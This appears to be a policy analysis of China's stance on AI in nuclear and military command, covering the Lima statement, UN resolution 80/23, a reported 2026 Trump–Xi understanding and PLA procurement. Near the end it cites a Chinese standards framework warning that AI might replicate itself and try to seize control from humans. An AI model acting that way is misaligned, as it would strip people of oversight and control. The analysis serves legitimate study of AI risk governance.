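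Launch on warning is compatible with a promise of no first use as long as the warning is correct. A country that launches on a false warning has used nuclear weapons first without meaning to. Under such a policy, China's pledge would depend on the accuracy of its sensors and of the software that interprets their data.

A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, and one from a submarine could take much less. In that time, Chinese officers would have to detect the missiles, confirm that they were real, reach Xi and send out his order. Software could make detection and confirmation considerably faster, but it would save little time on the decision itself, which a leader can make in a few seconds if he trusts what he is told. So as China shifts to a faster posture, it is most tempted to automate detection and confirmation, which the Lima wording leaves out.

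China did give up one important option in Lima, or at least made it embarrassing to adopt. A Chinese system that launched nuclear weapons entirely on its own would be hard to reconcile with the statement. A government might want such a system if it feared losing its leaders in a first strike, because it could then retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this purpose, usually called Perimeter, although people still had a role in it.

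An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose first that China has no use for an automatic decision. Leaders who fear an AI catastrophe might then have had a 50% chance of accepting the sentence, and leaders without that fear a 45% chance. Someone who began with a 50% belief that China's leaders are worried should raise it to only 53%. Now suppose that automatic retaliation has some appeal. Both kinds of leader would be less willing to give it up, especially the unworried ones, so the chances might be 45% and 30%. The same 50% belief should then rise to 60%. The Lima statement is therefore moderately good evidence at best, and only for someone who thinks that Beijing saw real value in automatic retaliation.

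China may have given up more diplomatically than militarily by agreeing to the statement. If Sullivan is right about Russia's opposition, China publicly took a position that its closest great-power partner disliked. A government indifferent to AI risk would have had less reason to do that, but it might have done so anyway to improve relations with Washington.

### Why Lima and not Seoul

China turned down a nuclear clause in Seoul that September and accepted one in Lima in November. The change has four common explanations, and the later UN vote helps test some of them.

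One is the forum, since in Seoul China would have been one of dozens of signatories to a text written by other countries, while in Lima Xi spoke alongside Biden about an arrangement between their two countries. Xi told Biden at the same meeting that the two countries should "treat each other as equals", and a joint affirmation suits that aim better than being one of many signatories. China's usual preference for the UN cannot explain the change, because neither meeting was held under the UN.

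Another explanation is that China objected to the wording of the broader clause, either because it wanted AI in its early-warning system or because it didn't want to discuss that system. The narrower Lima sentence would have removed that objection. China's conduct in 2025 supports this explanation, since it declined to vote for a UN text that also went beyond the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though the UN is the forum it says it prefers. If the wording was the obstacle, China has been protecting its freedom to use AI in the steps where a false alarm would arise, which weakens the case that Beijing fears accidental nuclear war.

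A simpler explanation is that China was saving the concession for its talks with Washington. If those talks took more than a year, they were already under way when the Seoul summit met, and China had good reason not to make the same concession to 60 other countries two months before the deal with Washington without getting anything in return. In that case, China would not have changed its mind between September and November, and its refusal in Seoul would be very weak evidence of its view of AI in nuclear command.

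The last explanation is that the statement was a parting gesture. Biden was about to leave office, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the meeting as focused on cooperation during the change of government. A promise made then carried little risk of follow-up, because the officials who had asked for it would soon be gone. It also had an audience beyond Biden, since Xi said he was ready to work with both him and his successor. But this explanation does not show why the two governments chose this sentence or spent a year negotiating it.

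The most plausible account combines these explanations. China saved the concession for the United States and made sure it was narrow, which would mean that Chinese officials cared about the exact wording. A cooperation advocate can argue that governments don't spend a year negotiating a statement they consider meaningless, so Beijing may treat this one as a real limit. A hawk can reply that a government afraid of AI starting a nuclear war would have agreed within weeks to a statement so obviously in its interest.

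The hawk's reply is reasonable, but it assumes that Chinese officials judged the sentence on its merits. According to Sullivan, they distrusted the United States, which had proposed it. Officials who suspect a trap in every American proposal may spend months examining even a harmless one, whatever they believe about AI, so the delay is better evidence of distrust than of indifference to AI risk.

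### The 2025 resolution on nuclear command

A year after Lima, Mexico proposed a General Assembly resolution that could turn the idea into a more general rule. Mexico had begun consultations in July 2025, and its delegate said the text included no budget and no new mechanism (United Nations, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

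The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a danger that AI safety writers would recognise. It warns that AI could reduce human oversight of nuclear command and shorten the time for a response, and that malfunctions, intrusions and hallucinations (false outputs that a system presents as fact) could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes", including accidental nuclear use.

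The resolution also demands much more of governments than the Lima statement. It demands that people keep control and oversight of the "command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons. These would include the systems that transmit orders and those that produce much of the analysis that reaches a leader, though perhaps not every radar and satellite. It urges nuclear powers to publish policies guaranteeing that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to report to international forums on how they carry them out. An automatic retaliation system of the kind described above would be very hard to reconcile with these provisions.

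China abstained, as did India and Pakistan. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* gives the result as 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstaining, and lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents.

The resolution approvingly quoted statements by four of these states: the Lima affirmation by China and the United States, and a French and British commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States, Britain and France then voted against the resolution. China did not, although it had made a weaker promise than Britain and France. A state's vote on this resolution was evidently a poor guide to whether it accepted human control of nuclear weapons.

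States abstained for different reasons. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, called the topic important but wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations transcript. Switzerland voted for the resolution as a whole but abstained on the paragraph about malfunctions and hallucinations, partly because it thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. Egypt was harsher and regretted that the nuclear powers had "elected to turn their back" despite Mexico's efforts to accommodate them.

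China probably disliked the request to publish policies and report on them, whatever it thought of AI, because it keeps the details of its nuclear forces secret. The resolution treats human control as an interim safeguard until states eliminate all nuclear weapons, a goal China supports in principle. China's abstention would make equal sense if it accepts human control but does not want outsiders asking about its command system, or if it wants to keep AI in that system.

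The American vote is no easier to interpret, since the United States had proposed the Lima sentence. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against both of that autumn's resolutions on military AI. Those votes do not show that American officials had decided to let machines launch missiles, and China's abstention, a milder response, does not show that Chinese officials had either.

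The resolution also indicates how far the Lima commitment had spread. It urged "other similar explicit declarations" by nuclear powers, and citing the strongest existing ones would have supported that call. It cited the statement from Lima and the one by France and Britain, but none by Russia or by the five recognised nuclear powers together. A joint statement by the five would be a natural next step, since China meets the other four regularly to discuss nuclear risks. It would also test Sullivan's account of the Russian obstacle, because China would have to press Moscow to agree.

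China could also act on its own by publishing the policy that the resolution asks for and stating which of the six steps it reserves for people. A promise that officers will confirm any warning of attack from independent sources before it reaches Xi would somewhat slow China's response in a crisis, but it would address the danger of a false alarm, which the Lima statement does not. A government that did not fear such an accident would have little reason to make that promise.

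## The 2026 Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions

Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made by AI. If Xi did agree, he went well beyond the nuclear promise he made in Lima two years earlier, but Bessent's statement is almost the only evidence of the agreement.

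Bessent said "SI", short for "super intelligence", because the Trump administration now uses that term for AI in general. His remarks therefore cover the AI that armies have today as well as more powerful systems that do not yet exist.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

The preparations began in late September, when Xi visited Washington for three days. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue to be held in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to China's readout, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump, however, told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting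 on brakes" and that he would rather not open up American AI to China while the United States was ahead.

Bessent leads US relations with China and had met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he announced the dialogue had begun, but it is not clear that negotiators had held a session. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as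 due and noted that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Both governments announced the channel, so it is better documented than the promise on military decisions. Setting it up requires little sacrifice, but using it might require more, because a government that warned its main rival that one of its own models had escaped control would be admitting a weakness. Such a warning from Beijing would be much stronger evidence of concern than its agreement to create the channel.

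### Three versions of one promise

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

1. "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
2. "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
3. "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

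These are different promises. Read literally, the first applies even to a single drone choosing a target. The second applies only to major actions, and the third only to the start of a major operation, after which machines could fight on their own.

The difference matters for the radar-hunting swarm from the earlier examples. The swarm satisfies the third version because a commander orders the launch. It fails the first because no human helps choose which radars the drones destroy. Under the second, the answer depends on whether destroying an enemy's air defences is "major", which it could be, since such an attack might start a war.

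Neither government has defined what counts as a major military action. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that the two governments also have to decide how much human participation is enough. A person could be "involved" by being in the loop, by being on the loop, or merely by accepting whatever the software recommends.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations.

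Trump's own remarks were vaguer. At the White House on 20 November he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He had told NBC the day before that both leaders thought at least some minimum limits would be good. When asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). He did not mention military decisions in any of these remarks. If the presidents did not discuss definitions of any kind, "major military actions" may be Bessent's phrase rather than one Xi heard.

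American plans suggest that the United States interprets the understanding loosely. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Unless the administration intends to drop that plan, it must believe that the understanding allows more autonomous weapons, and China could claim that it allows more Chinese ones too.

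### What the Chinese readout contains

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), appeared on the afternoon of the meeting, a day before Bessent's interview. It has one sentence from Xi on AI, at the end of a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs and telephone fraud. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

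The readout confirms the general phrase but not the military commitment, since it does not mention military decisions, weapons or guardrails. It attributes the sentence on AI to Xi alone. The passage on what both presidents agreed covers an action plan for "constructive strategic stability", their term for the relationship, and does not mention AI.

It is unclear which risks Xi had in mind. Rediff (2026) quotes an English version of the sentence about preventing "security risks associated with AI". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Xi could have meant AI systems escaping control, people using AI to carry out attacks, or both.

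Chinese officials used this language well before Shenzhen. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi had made the same appeal at the White House in September. Earlier that month, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called for timely measures to prevent loss of control and promised to keep AI "controllable", according to Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？外交部回应* (2026). China had applied the principle to weapons as early as 2021. Xi would very probably have repeated it in Shenzhen whether or not he had promised Trump anything new.

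The omission of the military point doesn't prove that Xi rejected it. The Chinese readout from Lima also left out military AI. The Foreign Ministry soon corrected that omission, but no similar correction seems to have followed this time. The week after the summit, VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The White House had not put it in writing and did not answer a request for further comment before Frudd published his article.

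A smaller disagreement in September gives another reason for caution. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". When a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about this, the spokesperson replied that the presidents had discussed AI in depth and that China attached importance to the American position (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026)). In the Shenzhen readout, Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence (*rengong zhineng*), and only Trump speaks of superintelligence (*chaoji zhineng*). American officials had reported agreement on a term that China received politely but did not adopt, and the same could have happened with military decisions.

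### Shenzhen beside Lima

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Anything from all military decisions by AI to the launch of major operations |
| Who published the wording | Both governments, in the same words | Neither government; Bessent gave it in an interview |
| Precision | One narrow act, though unclear about orders given in advance | "Major" and "involved" both undefined |
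| Means of checking | None | None announced |

The wider scope could be valuable because it would cover conventional attacks ordered by AI, which could escalate to nuclear war. Such escalation is one of the main routes from military AI to catastrophe. For example, an AI system that ordered a conventional missile attack on an American aircraft carrier would violate all three of Bessent's versions but not the Lima statement.

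Bessent's first version might cover part of nuclear early warning, which the Lima wording leaves out. If software makes a "military decision" when it classifies a radar signal as an incoming missile, an officer would have to take part, as Petrov did. The other two versions would not require this, because classifying a signal is neither a military action nor the launch of an operation.

The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima commitment but may be less precise. A government accused of breaking the Lima commitment would have to argue about who decided on nuclear war. Under the Shenzhen understanding, it could reply that the action was not major, or that a human was involved because an officer had been watching a screen. The other side could use the planned military crisis communications to ask what had happened, but it would have to trust the answer.

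The summit also did not visibly extend the Lima sentence to Russia. Xi and Trump met President Vladimir Putin the same day, and Xi said that "every effort must be made to prevent nuclear war" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026)). KJZZ reported that the three leaders agreed only to continue discussing nuclear risks.

### How far to trust an American account

Bessent had reasons to make the understanding sound firmer than it was. He counted it among the major achievements of a trip that had produced few concrete results, and he had helped build the AI dialogue himself. He also had reason to want good news from the summit. CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実* reports that days earlier the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, a move the Chinese Foreign Ministry called a typical case of economic coercion.

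On the other hand, he is one of the more hawkish members of Trump's cabinet on China and had little wish to flatter Beijing. In the same interview he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and insisted that America must stay ahead. Inventing the agreement would also have risked a public contradiction. China does not appear to have denied his account, but this is weak confirmation, because a denial would have embarrassed Trump just after a friendly summit and made it look as if China wanted machines to decide on war.

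Bessent may also have overstated what happened without meaning to. Trump could have raised military decisions, Xi could have answered with his usual phrase about human control, and the American side could have taken that as agreement.

Invented numbers help separate doubts about Bessent from doubts about the promise itself. Suppose Chinese leaders who fear an AI catastrophe would have an 80% chance of agreeing privately to such a request, and leaders without that fear would have a 65% chance, since agreeing requires little of them. Suppose also that Bessent would announce an agreement 90% of the time if Xi had agreed, and 30% of the time if Xi had only repeated his usual phrase. The chance that Bessent announces an agreement is then 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 78% if the leaders are worried, and 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 69% if they are not.

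| What an observer learns | Probability if leaders are worried | Probability if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that they are worried, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent claims that Xi agreed | 78% | 69% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Xi certainly agreed in private | 80% | 65% | 1.2 | 55% |
| China publishes a specific promise | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% |

With these numbers, replacing Bessent's account with a perfect recording of the meeting would raise the belief by only two points. The evidence is weak mainly because a private promise with undefined terms is easy to give, so neither cooperation advocates nor hawks can show much about Chinese fears by settling whether Bessent was accurate.

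### What a Chinese text would add

A published Chinese version would settle whether China accepts the commitment. It would also make the commitment harder to break, because other governments could quote it at the UN and Chinese officers would have to treat it as their leaders' stated policy. China had an obvious audience for it that week at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, which was debating autonomous weapons.

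The wording would matter as much as publication itself. If China wrote only that military AI must remain under human control, it would be repeating its 2021 position paper, and the likelihood ratio would stay close to 1. The higher figure in the table is for a text that restricts the PLA. For example, the text could require a named commander to order any attack on another country's forces, and require that the commander have time to examine the evidence behind a machine's recommendation.

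That would be a real sacrifice if Liao is right that the PLA wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. He also thinks governments still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and he wants them to develop these before a disaster forces them to. Working through such scenarios together would require Chinese and American officials to say which actions they consider major. They could write the results into the action plan that the presidents agreed to in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

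## What the Chinese military builds and what its writers fear

Outsiders can check China's promises on military AI mainly by comparing them with what the PLA buys, tests and deploys. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". Most public evidence comes from documents that the PLA and its suppliers published for their own reasons, such as finding contractors or advertising products.

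### War at machine speed

Chinese military planners divide modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation gives the forces modern machines, informatisation connects them through networks, and intelligentisation adds AI. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reports that in 2017 Xi urged the PLA to speed up intelligentisation. The Department of Defense's annual report on Chinese military power, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), lists developing all three together among China's goals for 2027.

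"Intelligentised warfare" means fighting with AI throughout the armed forces, from supply depots to missiles. Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, found that the PLA had released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and that Chinese definitions of intelligentisation were purposely vague. Outsiders therefore have to reconstruct the doctrine from related concepts and the writings of individual officers.

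The Pentagon calls multi-domain precision warfare the PLA's core operational concept. The PLA would connect its sensors and forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks under a centralised command. AI would process their data and help commanders find weak points in the American military system, such as communication networks and command centres, and strike them quickly. Observing, deciding and acting first could let the PLA attack before its opponent understands what is happening.

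In this concept AI informs commanders, who still decide. Some Chinese authors expect AI to make decisions too. The Washington Times (2026) describes a report in which Chai Shan, a PLA author, calls AI-driven air combat inevitable. Chai expects groups of uncrewed aircraft to coordinate and adapt by themselves, under AI systems that make and manage decisions. A US Air Force think tank judged that Chai's report had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

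Speed is hard to reconcile with close human control. If a hundred drones each need a person's approval to attack, the army needs either a hundred operators or a lot of time. An army that wants to outpace its enemy will be tempted to let the drones attack while one officer supervises, and to give that officer less and less time to step in. China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons would allow this as long as people could still suspend the attack.

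### Requests, contracts and parades

The largest public study of what the PLA wants from AI is *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026). They collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests in a larger set of procurement documents, used the model to translate them, and then read a large subset themselves.

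PLA units wanted software to detect submarines in sonar data, track ships, forecast political unrest from news and social media, and produce deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons and could not tell whether suppliers had delivered anything that worked.

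The study also mostly leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET planned to cover separately, so it is better evidence about software for commanders than about weapons. Readers cannot check its quotations, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references as too sensitive.

A contract is better evidence than a request because a supplier has at least agreed to deliver something. *Machines in the Alleyways* mentions a separate CSET study of 2,857 AI-related contract award notices from the same two years. That study analysed 338 suppliers and found that nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership. These firms won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. Much of the PLA's AI thus comes from companies that also sell to civilians, so a flaw in a commercial product could reach the armed forces.

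In a 2025 investigation republished by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters examined hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and only one mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen. Two dozen tenders and patents were for drones that could recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. Reuters could not establish whether all of these products existed.

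Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters, which reported the claim, could not verify it, and the speed is useful only if the assessments are accurate.

The use of DeepSeek has spread to tasks closer to combat. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. They also found that a military unit in Anhui Province had sought a cyber training range with functions for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have also used leading American models to train AI systems for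 defence.

The public has seen much more hardware than software. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft were the main attraction at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. The PLA's exercises are more informative. The Syrian state news agency SANA summarises a November 2026 report by a US congressional commission, which found that PLA exercises that year had used AI to recognise targets, allocate fire and support command decisions.

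| Stage | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Public display | Autonomous combat aircraft at the 2025 parade | The airframe exists, though its software may not work |
| Research or patent | Beihang University's patent filing on using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions | Somebody is developing the idea |
| Request | A DeepSeek-based command system for uncrewed vehicles | A PLA unit wants it |
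| Contract | The 2,857 award notices | A supplier has agreed to deliver it |
| Exercise | AI target recognition in 2026 | Troops have practised with it |
| Regular service | Largely a state secret, according to Reuters | Commanders rely on it |

There is strong evidence that the Chinese military is experimenting broadly with AI, but only weak evidence that it has put AI into regular service. Neither Reuters nor Probasco and colleagues claimed to have found a Chinese weapon in service that chooses and attacks people without human approval. The Pentagon's report adds little detail. DefenseScoop lists the areas in which the report found Chinese investment in 2024, including uncrewed systems, intelligence and cyber operations, but the list does not show how well the systems work or how much control humans have over them.

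### What Chinese defence writers fear

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or using it. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most of the other authors whose employers he could identify were civilian academics.

Many of these writers worried that nobody could explain why an AI system had made a recommendation, that enemies could feed it false data, and that officers would rely on it too much. Most of those he cites thought that such technologies could weaken strategic stability, the conditions that discourage nuclear powers from attacking each other, by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and making a conflict harder to contain. One warned against using poorly understood algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. Another argued that people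 might be unable to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society.

In CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, Bresnick sums up Chinese military writers' fear as "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, possibly including nuclear escalation. This meets the definition of catastrophic AI risk, but the danger is mostly accidental war between states, and runaway machines are a smaller theme. Eight of Bresnick's examples of the writers' concerns are about explaining what AI does, and only two are about controlling it.

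These articles are better evidence of sincere concern than diplomatic speeches are. Their writers wrote in Chinese for other Chinese specialists, so they had little reason to reassure Washington. They also had reason to keep quiet, because criticising the PLA can damage a career.

But Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence the authors have, and some of them may know little about secret programmes. He also picked the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common these worries are among Chinese defence writers.

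Many of the complaints are about weapons that might not work, which would trouble any army. The writers worried that China lacked combat data for training AI because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Researchers at a naval academy in Dalian complained that some military records were still on paper. The writers also thought the PLA's standards and testing were too weak. This complaint matters more for catastrophic risk, because poor testing could let a dangerous system into service.

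Despite their fears, the Chinese writers appeared to favour building military AI because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of defeating stronger adversaries. Bresnick identified at least one who explicitly advised caution in using it. To address their fears, the writers usually called for more trustworthy AI, and CSET's *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks* presents this as a correction to the assumption in American accounts that Chinese experts don't care about trustworthiness.

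### Why the Party wants machines that obey

Another reason the Communist Party insists on human control is to keep its command over the army. Mao's rule that the Party must command the gun is still the PLA's first principle, and in most units a political commissar shares authority with the military commander. Machines that chose their own targets would operate outside this system of Party control.

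Xi has enforced the principle harshly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs Year in Review* (2025) describes continuing purges of senior officers the leadership considered not loyal enough. A year later the commission found that the purges had concentrated military power more than at any time since Mao, as Gertz reports in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*.

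Distrust of subordinates makes autonomous weapons less attractive, as Kania argued in 2018, but it makes software that advises headquarters more attractive. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA may want such software partly because it lacks confidence in its officers' judgement. A leader who distrusts his generals might prefer a program's assessment if he is sure that nobody has tampered with it, because a program has no faction or ambition.

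The Party may take "human control" to mean control by the right people, so it could sincerely call for human control while giving AI a larger role in its own decisions. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would find this inadequate, because a false warning is most dangerous when it reaches the few people who can start a war. The purges may increase that danger. An officer who wrongly overrules the software could look disloyal as well as incompetent, so he has a strong incentive to pass on its warning.

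Centralised decision-making may also prevent the PLA from making good use of decision-support software, as Bresnick notes in *China Bets Big on Military AI*. If every recommendation needs approval from the top, the PLA loses much of the speed it wanted.

### The American baseline

The United States has a public rule on autonomy in weapons, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, though the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

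China has no known public counterpart. Its position papers state principles for all countries and give no instructions to Chinese officers or engineers. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must check whether new weapons are lawful, but the Lieber Institute finds that China reveals very little about how it does this and that other major powers are also secretive. The PLA may have strict internal rules, but if it keeps them secret, foreigners can't judge them or give China credit for them.

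A country can adopt a public rule without building less. The Pentagon has used AI to analyse intelligence since 2017, according to Defense One (2026). Its Maven Smart System helps commanders make decisions, as many of the systems in the PLA's requests would. Reuters reported in 2025 that the United States aimed to deploy thousands of autonomous drones by the end of that year to offset China's larger numbers. The United States has since announced a command dedicated to autonomous warfare.

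### Does building mean not caring?

The writers Bresnick studied both feared military AI and wanted China to have it. This weakens the hawkish argument that leaders who feared AI would not put it into every part of their armed forces. In an interview for Lawfare, Bresnick explained that Chinese experts worry that they are still behind the United States and that the gap may be widening, which gives them a reason to build military AI despite fearing it.

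Almost any large military power would be building AI now, whatever its leaders feared, so China's programmes are weak evidence about whether its leaders are worried about catastrophic AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that China would have a 90% chance of running programmes this broad if its leaders were worried and a 97% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio would be about 0.93, and someone who started out 50% confident that they are worried should lower that confidence only to 48%.

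Rivalry does not explain everything the PLA builds, however. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues studied were for ways to overcome American strengths at sea and in space, especially submarines, which could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. China would want to find those submarines even if the United States had no military AI. The PLA also invested heavily in AI-enabled drones and swarms before the war in Ukraine showed how useful drones could be, according to ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

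In negotiations, a government that builds a weapon only because its rival has one should be willing to give it up if the rival does too, while one that wants the weapon for its own plans will refuse or ask for much more in return. Cooperation advocates who attribute Chinese programmes to fear of the United States should therefore expect China to accept mutual limits on swarms more readily than limits on software for finding submarines.

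Most of this software, like programs that translate documents or predict tides, has little to do with catastrophe. The systems that matter most are those that could start or widen a war, such as software that interprets an enemy's intentions, cyber tools that attack by themselves, and weapons that nobody can recall. Counting AI projects treats them all alike, so even a complete list of Chinese programmes would be weak evidence of how much China fears catastrophe unless it described how each system worked.

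### Design choices that would show fear

How China designs its weapons is better evidence of its concern about catastrophic AI risk than how many it builds, because two armies can build the same drone with very different safeguards. But many safeguards have ordinary explanations, since any competent army wants weapons that hit the right target and the Party wants weapons that obey. The table shows whether each of these motives would lead to a safeguard even if nobody feared an AI catastrophe.

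| Safeguard | Would military competence alone explain it? | Would the Party's desire for obedience alone explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testers can keep an unreliable system out of service | Yes | Yes |
| A weapon's software stops learning before deployment | Probably, because it makes the weapon predictable | Yes |
| A drone breaks off its attack when it loses contact | Often not, because an enemy could then defeat it by jamming | Yes |
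| Officers must check an AI warning against independent sources | Partly, but it takes time | Not necessarily, because it gives officers more influence |
| Leaders do without AI forecasts of an enemy's intentions in a crisis | No | No, because forecasts reduce their dependence on officers |

The safeguards at the top of the table are weak evidence that China fears AI, because it would have good reasons to adopt them anyway. Making drones break off when they lose contact would sacrifice combat effectiveness, but China's leaders might require it only to ensure obedience. The last two safeguards would be the best evidence that the leaders fear AI itself, because both would slow the PLA down and make the leaders more dependent on its officers.

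The available evidence on the last safeguard points slightly towards indifference. The PLA has asked for systems that forecast political events and help commanders plan their response. Its interest in using a commercial language model to command uncrewed vehicles also seems careless for an organisation afraid of losing control, since such models are hard to predict. But these were requests, many probably for trials, and a cautious army might run a trial to find out whether a system is safe.

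Procurement documents could provide a better test. Probasco and colleagues found some of them surprisingly specific, so researchers could check whether requests for uncrewed systems use terms such as human approval, emergency stop and loss of contact. They could also compare requests for weapons with requests for harmless equipment to see whether the PLA demands more safeguards where failure would be worse.

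Suppose the PLA had a 30% chance of putting strict and costly safeguards into its public requests if China's leaders were worried about catastrophic AI risk, and a 10% chance if they were not. If we initially thought the leaders were 50% likely to be worried, finding such safeguards would raise that to 75%. Not finding them would lower it only to 44%, because the PLA could have put the same requirements in classified documents.

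## What China's civilian AI safety documents say about weapons

Chinese government bodies have published far more about the safety of civilian AI than the PLA has about the safety of its own AI. Several of their documents deal with loss of control, and one describes an AI that copies itself and tries to take power from humans. Hardly anything in the documents applies to the PLA, though European and American rules for civilian AI also leave out the armed forces. If the same standards did apply to the PLA, outsiders would know much more about how it is supposed to control its systems.

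### From the 2023 initiative to Xi's 2026 speech

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023, and China sent it to the UN Secretary-General within a week (China, 2023). It is a list of nonbinding proposals to other governments. Its one sentence on military AI asks all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt "a prudent and responsible attitude" to it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023).

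In a separate paragraph, China asked "R&D entities" to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". PLA laboratories also develop AI, so the request, read literally, would include them. But the rest of that paragraph is about explainable systems, accurate data and risk-based testing, which are ordinary concerns for regulators of civilian products.

Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union at a British summit on the most capable AI models. The signatories recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned "unintended issues of control". They made no binding promises and wrote nothing about armed forces. By signing, China acknowledged catastrophic AI risk but took no position on whether its own military might cause it.

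The most vivid Chinese description of loss of control is in a 2024 document from TC260, a national standards committee on cybersecurity. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warns that AI might acquire outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans". The committee released it on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The next day, the Seoul summit adopted the blueprint on military AI that China declined to endorse.

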